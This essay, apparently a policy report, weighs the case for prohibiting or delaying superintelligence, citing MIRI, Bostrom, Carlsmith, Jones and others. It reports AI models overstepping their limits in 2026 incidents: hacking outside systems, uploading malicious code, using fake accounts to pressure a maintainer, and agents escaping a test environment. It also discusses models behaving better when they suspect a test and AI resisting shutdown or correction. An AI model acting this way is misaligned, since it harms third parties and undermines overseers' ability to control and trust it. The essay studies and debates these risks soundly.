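A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned space-based missile interceptors, on the reasoning that defences would push each side to build more missiles. The United States still designed a system of small orbiting interceptors, Brilliant Pebbles, in the late 1980s, but cancelled it in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. It left the treaty in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space, and by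 the end of that year the Space Force had begun awarding contracts for prototypes. Russia wants missiles that can evade a shield, and the United States wants a shield against such missiles, so each side's revival gives the other a reason for its own.

Restraint can end without any cheating, as it did with landmines in some countries. Most of the world's states joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, though the United States, Russia and China never did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours decided they might need mines to slow an attack. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025. Finland, which had destroyed about a million mines to comply, left in January 2026, and Poland left in February.

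All five gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires. Ukraine was already at war, and a member at war can't leave until the war ends. In 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for that.

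## Whether the reasons for not building apply to superintelligence

A government that gives up a weapon usually knows roughly what the weapon would do. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so the case against building one relies on arguments and on how weaker systems behave.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising argument against building superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a prohibition that would still allow many other kinds of AI. Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which launched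 the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. More than 30,000 people signed it within days.

The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They disagree about whether this is a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". By the definition used here, the proposal is a moratorium because it would end once the conditions were met.

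The shared case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody can yet ensure that it would do what its developers intend.
3. A failure could be worldwide and irreversible.
4. People can get most of the benefits without it, or can wait for them.
5. So nobody should build it until stated conditions are met.

In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act. The argument can work with much lower numbers. If there are even odds that superintelligence arrives soon, even odds that it then doesn't do what its developers intend, and even odds that the failure is irreversible, the chance of disaster is still one in eight.

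### How soon it might arrive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of the idea that AI will soon transform everything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. A new ability affects the economy only after companies have built products, reorganised work and dealt with regulation. Events have largely supported them so far. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they noted that economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was growing even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

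But slow adoption doesn't make AI development slow. A laboratory could build a dangerous system while most firms were still learning to use the previous one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar point about criminals, who can do harm with AI before businesses adopt it.

They also argue that AI able to do virtually everything people do can't be developed in a laboratory alone. It would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of development. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument, and was written with three forecasters who expect much faster progress. The forecasters' median dates for such AI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. All five writers expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. This already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics,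 where AI had solved some long-standing open problems by late 2026. Mathematical proofs are easier to check than most work, so success there doesn't guarantee success everywhere. Still, it has become harder to deny the modest claim that such AI may be built soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree in that article that if such AI arrives within a decade, their framework will have failed. Their view is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that superintelligence is close, and offers little support for building it. If they are right, society would lose very little for many years under a prohibition, though governments might still acquire troubling powers to enforce it.

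### Whether anyone could control it

Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI gives good answers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and can't read the result well enough to predict what it will do. Because training rewards behaviour, it may produce goals that merely coincided with good behaviour during training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their analogy with evolution. People who liked sweet food got more energy and left more children, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Similarly, if an AI trained to win people's approval had enough power, it might drug them so that they always expressed approval.

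A system with the wrong goal would also have reasons to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or gives it a different one. This doesn't require emotions or a survival instinct. A chess program protects its queen because doing so helps it win.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that evolution had no engineers who could stop it, run tests and change course. AI might also help researchers solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Their first claim seems too strong, since a system might do useful research without being able to overpower anyone. But its work would be hard to check, because safety has no equivalent of a proof-checker that covers everything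 people care about.

Results from 2026 give some support to both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, which suggests good behaviour can carry over to new situations. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This admission is more credible because Anthropic sells these models.

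Researchers can reduce bad behaviour, sometimes by a lot, but they can't yet predict when the improvement will hold. Narayanan, Kapoor and the three forecasters agree that alignment is unsolved. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards to contain a misaligned system, while the forecasters think those safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted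 evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

A worse incident occurred in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute's researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful.

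These incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably control even the systems they have now. The British replay also fits MIRI's warning that an AI can answer ethical questions correctly without acting on the answers. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would seek power for its own ends, because people had given these models hacking tasks and the models went too far in carrying them out. A far more capable AI that recklessly pursued an assigned task could still be extremely dangerous, but the incidents can't show whether anyone could stop it.

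Newer Claude models attacked less often in the British replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested. The public record may also be incomplete. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents may go unreported, and cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as an example of the risk.

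### Whether a failure would be final

MIRI argues that developers would have only one chance to get superintelligence right. They can safely test a system that is too weak to take over, but this doesn't show what a stronger system would do if it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on such tests to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars.

Kraus points out that this assumes a clear division between systems that are safe to study and systems that could kill everyone. If abilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation to help test the next. A misaligned AI might also lose, because better security could stop it from copying itself, other AI systems could read its messages, and people would resist. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of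 intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), similarly distinguish capability from power. An AI could be better than people at nearly every task and still have no authority to do anything.

This is the best objection to the claim that superintelligence would lead to extinction. Its weakness is that people can give AI power. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than she does. Their advice keeps proving right and her competitors act on similar advice immediately, so eventually she does nothing but approve their proposals. Narayanan, Kapoor and the forecasters agree that AI should not control technology companies, data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. But the leading laboratories have already handed most of their coding to AI.

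Kraus also doubts the book's fictional account of a takeover, partly because the developers in it do no real safety testing. Actual developers and governments did test their models in 2026, which supports him. But the models reached outside systems through those tests, so testing is a safeguard only if the testers can contain the models.

The evidence doesn't show whether failure would be final. But it makes MIRI's 90% look overconfident, because that figure requires every safeguard to fail and every hopeful assumption about gradual progress to be wrong. A much smaller probability would still be alarming. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has suggested 10% within 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments, and at another time said he really thought the risk was above 50%.

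### What people would give up

Aguirre lists the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence, including cures for most diseases, an end to ageing, fusion power, molecular manufacturing and better decisions. He thinks "Tool AI", which would stay under human control, could deliver many of these, though more slowly. The protein-structure program AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Some of the others, such as molecular manufacturing, would be dangerous if they arrived suddenly.

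Allowing only narrow AI tools would sacrifice more than AlphaFold's success suggests. Most of the AI behind the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 was general-purpose, and such a rule would have excluded it. Aguirre would permit some general systems, so the loss under his proposal depends heavily on which ones.

The normal-technology view supports Aguirre's case. If businesses and hospitals are slow to adopt AI, they still have years of benefits to gain from existing systems. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, as saying that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of strong growth. People who are dying now can't wait that long, and the harm of delay to them is the most serious objection to this premise.

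### When the prohibition would end

MIRI would halt progress at least until scientists agreed that they could build superintelligence without destroying humanity. The October signatories add public support as a condition. They don't specify in their short statement who would judge whether either condition had been met, and it is unclear what evidence could produce a scientific consensus. If MIRI is right that tests on weaker systems can't show whether superintelligence would be safe, scientists would need a theory they could trust without a full trial. MIRI thinks this could take several generations of researchers, so the prohibition might last as long as one with no conditions for lifting it.

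Aguirre proposes a more practical standard. Developers of the most capable systems would have to estimate the probability of a dangerous failure and give regulators good reason to believe the estimate, much as aviation engineers do. The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof, such as one showing that people can always shut the system down. Researchers can prove such things about short, simple programs, but not yet about large AI models.

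Narayanan and Kapoor dislike this approach. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They would rather invest in resilience, which means helping society withstand attacks and recover from them. For instance, hospitals could use AI to find security flaws in their own software, and laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA.

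The case for resilience against criminals and terrorists is strong. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them more than attackers. But a society can't recover from permanently losing control to an AI. Resilience could make this less likely by denying the AI easy targets, but it is not a substitute for caution if one failure would be enough to cause it.

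### Danger, consent and dignity

Fear of catastrophe, the main reason for giving up mirror bacteria, is also a reason not to build superintelligence if the premises about control and irreversibility hold. Biologists could support this fear with known facts about immune systems and mirror proteins, but nobody has an equally well-tested theory of what a superintelligence would want.

The objection about consent also applies to superintelligence, though in a different form. Nobody can ask a future child about cloning or gene editing, but most of the people who would bear the risk of superintelligence are alive and can answer. Aguirre complains that AI developers have never asked them. This is why the October statement requires public support as well as safety. The objection also resembles Jonas's view that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity.

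Yet billions of people can't each have a veto, so in practice consent means some kind of political decision. In the Future of Life Institute's own American poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, turned this into a claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people can want more regulation and still want their country to develop it first. The poll also didn't measure what people in other countries would accept.

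Arguments from dignity divide people more deeply. Aguirre describes superintelligence as a replacement for humanity, and thinks the human era would end even if the machines treated us well. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) treats the same prospect as a duty, because superintelligent machines would be humanity's "mind children". No safety test could settle this disagreement. The October statement does not rely on the dignity argument, since its two conditions would allow superintelligence that was safe and popular, whatever its effect on human dignity.

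Aguirre notes that developers could also create digital minds capable of suffering, and that no theory of consciousness is reliable enough to rule this out. This concern is the closest parallel to the worry about harming a cloned child, but few advocates of a prohibition emphasise it.

### Where the line would fall

Biologists can make mirror molecules without making a mirror cell, and they can describe the difference precisely. But useful and dangerous AI are built by the same researchers with the same methods and chips, and a developer may not know whether a new model is dangerous until after training it.

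Even the October campaign used two definitions. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and most office work but was poor at running a long project might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's. Yudkowsky and Soares use a stricter definition still, describing a system smarter than humanity as a whole.

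Aguirre proposes regulating AI systems according to whether they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that only answers questions may be general and intelligent without acting on its own. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault, while those who could show that their system lacked one would face lighter rules. But Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others. Adding software that lets a question-answering model act on its answers can often turn it into an agent.

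He therefore adds limits on compute, meaning the calculation that AI uses and the chips that supply it. No model could use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total or run faster than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that were common when he wrote. Inspectors can count calculations before anyone knows what a model can do, whereas enforcing a limit on ability requires building the model and testing it. Those tests are less reliable when a model behaves differently because it detects signs of a test.

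The drawback is that compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the guide gets worse with time. Image recognition, as mentioned earlier, came to need far less calculation for the same result, and Aguirre cites a fall by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved at that rate, then after five years the same ability would need

10^27 ÷ 2.5^5 ≈ 10^25 operations

Regulators would have to cut the limit about a hundredfold to keep developers from building the same systems. At that level, Aguirre would at first require developers only to report their work. Each cut would ban models that had been legal, many of them in ordinary use.

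A prohibition that covered only single models could also miss the most capable systems, because many copies can work together. Aguirre favours building capable systems out of several limited ones whose messages people can read, but he also says that many expert-level systems working together at high speed would probably amount to a superintelligence. Developers were already running large teams of agents in 2026.

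Narayanan and Kapoor ask advocates of limits to say exactly what they would forbid, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, releasing one without approval, or moving between countries as an AI researcher. Otherwise, they argue, governments will keep demanding more power as AI improves. Aguirre gives a more detailed answer than most, but it includes a limit that regulators would probably have to keep tightening. He argues that development should stop early because nobody knows which generation of models will be the first that people can't control, and because companies will be under great pressure to use whatever they have paid to build.

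## What a delay of advanced AI would cost

The earlier developers stop, the longer people go without any benefits superintelligence could bring. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. If a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, a ten-year delay might lead to around 600 million deaths that it could have prevented. As with the German reactors, nobody could identify the people who would have lived. Delay would also leave everyone exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that a superintelligence might help to prevent.

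Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in the most detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper shocked some readers because Bostrom is known for warning about extinction. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only more slowly. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, since people who refuse to play are safe, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation.

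### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live about another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people more expected years of life than never launching it when

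(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is not very useful, because few people want to give up superintelligence forever. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually. Bostrom therefore compares launching now with launching later, after more safety research. In his basic model, research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people die at a rate of 2.5% a year. The table gives the wait that maximises people's expected years of life.

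| Share of risk removed each year | *p* starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years. Longer delays are best only when the risk starts high and safety research makes moderate progress. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, it finishes too soon to need a long delay.

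This conclusion is fairly robust if research is fast, but not if it is slow. Suppose *p* starts at 50% and research removes 1% of the risk each year. In the basic model, it is best to launch immediately. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately again. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises the best wait to about four years. When research removes half the risk each year, the same changes only move the best wait between 3.2 and 3.9 years.

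Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because developers can study the real system and use it to help with the research. In his illustrative scenarios, the best pause at that point often lasts between a few months and a little over a year. Reaching that point sooner than developers otherwise would is often best too.

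This advice depends on guesses about how quickly researchers would learn from the finished system. It also depends on developers being able to study it without losing control of it, which looks doubtful after the break-ins of 2026, when models got into outside systems during tests.

### Whether to wait another year

In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses similar reasoning to Bostrom's but favours a longer delay. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

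Suppose a successful launch is worth *V* and a failed one is worth nothing. Launching now is then worth (1 − *p*) × *V* on average. Let *m* be the yearly background risk that a successful launch would remove, and *d* the amount by which *p* would fall over the next year. Waiting a year and then launching is worth

(1 − *m*) × (1 − *p* + *d*) × *V*

This is greater than the value of launching now if *d* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). Since *m* is small, waiting pays when approximately

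*d* > *m*(1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 20%. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so for individual deaths *m* is 0.75%. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts *p* by more than 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 percentage points. For existential risks other than AI, Carlsmith uses an *m* of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it cuts *p* by more than 0.08 percentage points.

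The speed at which *p* falls usually matters more than its level. With *m* at 0.75%, raising *p* from 20% to 60% only lowers the fall needed to justify waiting from 0.6 to 0.3 percentage points a year. The actual fall could be from zero to tens of points, depending on how well the research goes. If *p* were stuck at 60%, launching immediately would be best under the rule, since waiting would add deaths without making anyone safer. Many people would see that as a reason to distrust the rule.

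Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is more than three times Carlsmith's. Bostrom divides one by the 40 years that people have left on average, which assumes they are equally likely to die in any year. But most people are young and will die decades from now, so the death rate over the next few years is much lower. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at about 0.75% a year. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high, and for short delays he is right. Over several decades, the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so 0.75% would become too low.

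The best length of wait under the rule depends heavily on *m*. If *p* starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is less than a year when *m* is 2.5%, but about ten years when it is 0.75%. When *m* is 0.1%, it is about 29 years, though research seems unlikely to keep up a steady pace for that long.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. This hardly matters if success would give them 1,400 years, but it matters a lot if the benefit is smaller. Under Bostrom's full formula, with his death rate and *p* at 20%, waiting for the 1,400 years is justified only if *p* falls by at least about 1.9 percentage points a year. If success would raise people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, a fall of about 0.3 points a year is enough.

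The test also looks only one year ahead. A research programme that produced nothing for four years and then halved the risk would fail the test every year until the last, even though it might be well worth waiting for. Nobody can measure *p* or tell how fast it is falling. In one of Bostrom's models, developers learn about the risk from repeated safety tests, launching sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. This is better than fixing a date in advance only if the safety tests are informative, and some models already behave differently when they classify a situation as a test.

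An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. With *p* at 20%, someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year would want *p* to fall by 8 points before agreeing to wait a year. For a healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk is about 0.07%, a fall of 0.06 points would be enough. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor would gain most from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay. The rule also leaves out the side effects of enforcing a pause, which could outweigh everything else.

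### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people now alive, which leaves out most of what worries people about extinction. Readers raised this objection in comments on the online version. One pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Kulveit, the AI safety researcher who criticised the Mechanize essay, added that living people want things besides long and pleasant lives, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think counting only living people is right all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

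The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is unconvinced by this kind of disclaimer, because policymakers may adopt the conclusion and ignore the conditions. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in return for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom's surgery analogy does not resolve the problem of consent, since patients can refuse an operation, whereas most people would have no say in a launch.

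Carlsmith thinks that leaving future people out of the calculation would be "a morally glaring omission". They lose out from a delay only if some other catastrophe strikes first, so the lower figure of 0.1% applies to them. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, makes the opposite complaint. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes the usual argument for delay as treating the harm to living people as negligible. Carlsmith's argument avoids this problem because he counts both groups. He finds that even using the individual death rate, the fall in *p* needed to justify delay is less than one point a year. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though maybe not for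 decades. This is a judgment, but a delay of several years would hurt the business of Anthropic, his employer, so its interests don't explain his conclusion.

### When to resume

Carlsmith also criticises advocates of restraint who would wait for near-certainty. Since *p* can't fall below zero, waiting another year can't be worthwhile once *p* is lower than *m*. If *m* is 0.1%, that happens when the risk of launching falls below about 1 in 1,000. Even at a risk of 1 in 100, research would have to remove about a tenth of the remaining risk each year to justify waiting. Requiring mathematical proof or near-universal scientific agreement could therefore prolong a pause after it had started to do more harm than good.

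However, a low estimate of *p* could itself be wrong, as with the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, so people may need very strong evidence just to know that the risk is as low as 1%.

Different decision-makers would also stop waiting at different points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived a version of the rule five years before Bostrom's paper and noticed that selfish actors should accept more risk. If research cuts *p* by about a tenth each year and humanity's background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until *p* is about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at about 9%. Publishing a safety technique that cut *p* from 15% to 5% could therefore make things worse, because that government might launch when it would otherwise have waited.

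### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Some people want advanced AI mainly because it could make them rich. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. It is worth running for another year as long as

*v* < *g*/*δ*

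Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* starts at roughly 6. The ratio on the right is 10. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less.

The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, *v* doesn't reach 10 until people consume 55 times as much as now, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If people are more averse to risk, so that there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction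 is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, so it is best never to start.

Jones's second model treats extinction as a single risk taken at the start. With the more cautious preferences, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. This supports Bostrom's decision to focus on medicine. Wealth alone is a weak reason for people in rich countries to risk extinction, though Jones notes that people in poor countries would gain more from added wealth.

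In this model, caring more about the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings no medical benefits. If it does bring them, caring more about the future can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But the model assumes that if people don't use AI now, nobody will ever get those extra years. A delay would deprive only the people who died before it ended, so this result is a much better argument against a permanent ban than against a pause.

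Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, which many would dispute. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, he doesn't regard his results as predictions or recommendations. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found cases where some pause was best.

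### Whether narrower AI could save the same lives

The *m* in the delay rule is the risk of death that only superintelligence would remove. If narrower AI systems of the kind Aguirre favours could prevent half of all deaths, *m* would fall from 0.75% to about 0.4%, and a pause would need to achieve only half as much to be worthwhile. Bostrom accepts this principle, and says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people expected effective treatments for ageing within a few years.

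But he doubts that systems short of superintelligence would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments take years to test and distribute. Treatments invented by a superintelligence would face the same delays, but launching it a year later would still push each of them back by a year. Carlsmith also expects narrower AI to provide fewer of the benefits than Aguirre hopes. Nobody knows how much of medicine narrower AI could transform, so *m* is less certain than it appears from the number of deaths.

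### Whether a pause would make AI safer

A pause saves lives only if *p* falls while it lasts, and *p* could rise instead. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. Work might also move to less careful developers.

Much of the cost depends on what researchers are allowed to do during the pause. Some safety research, like Kutasov and colleagues' work on older Claude models, doesn't need the newest systems. But Carlsmith thinks human safety researchers are too few and too slow, and wants AI to do most of the research. A pause that allowed this would have to leave researchers with capable models and plenty of compute, which would make it harder to stop them from building something more dangerous.

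Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use a delay to make people more intelligent so they could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop them and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. At today's death rate, more than 600 million people would die in that time.

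## Who is pressing for limits on AI, and with what effect

Several of the groups that held back earlier technologies are now trying to hold back AI. Scientists have signed letters, voters have blocked data centres, legislators have proposed bans and campaigners have gone to court. By early December 2026 they had not won a law or a court order against building superintelligence, though one leading company had suspended some of its training.

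### Researchers whose employers sell the technology

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the leading AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk founded the AI company xAI the same year.

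Paul Berg's 1974 letter called for a similar pause, which happened largely because the signers were the ones who would have done the experiments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the 2023 letter, and most professors who did had no large training run to stop. The risks of stopping were also very different. A biologist who waited seven months risked being second to publish, while an AI company that waits may lose customers and investors, and employees who hold shares may lose much of their pay.

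Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, was still working there although he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Neither resigning nor staying does much to slow the company, which can replace an engineer who leaves, but Coxon's resignation had more effect on politicians.

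The closest thing to the pause called for in the 2023 letter came from one company, OpenAI. In July 2026 hundreds of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, also reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking. In September OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A spokesperson said this was not the first such pause and probably wouldn't be the last, according to Kommersant's Russian summary of an *Axios* report.

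This was restraint as defined here, but OpenAI itself decided which models to stop training and how much safety it would require before resuming. A model called GPT-6.2 Astra was available to the public by December.

### What the public objects to

Americans are uneasy about AI, and the parties differ little. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five people, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. Wiblin also reports that 67% say AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% say it is advancing too slowly.

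Someone who tells pollsters in the first question that they want to "keep" safety rules may be content with the light rules that exist, and there is no mention of a ban, a price or a foreign rival. The second question covers opinions about speed but not what anyone should do about it. The Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about a prohibition in its poll on superintelligence, but it campaigns for one. Together, the polls are good evidence that a law slowing AI would not be unpopular, but weaker evidence that voters would punish a politician who failed to pass one. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against the Republicans in the November 2026 elections.

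The data centre industry clearly lost in the local ballot measures held that day. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of about 45 measures on data centres, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

The voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, according to Landes. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* adds water use and air pollution. These are objections to having a large industrial building nearby, and most of them would apply equally to a data centre not used for AI. Voters who reject a data centre for these reasons may have no objection to AI.

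Opponents of nuclear power also built a national movement from local complaints. But a reactor has to be fairly near the people who use its electricity, whereas a company can train a model in any state or country that has enough power and will accept the data center. Local votes will therefore slow AI much less than local protests slowed nuclear power, unless so many places refuse that developers run short of sites.

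Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to connect the two causes. Their bill would stop construction of new data centres across the United States until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. According to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Senate sent the bill to a committee on 25 March, the day it was introduced. It had made no further progress by June.

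### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the ban is "not about AI in general".

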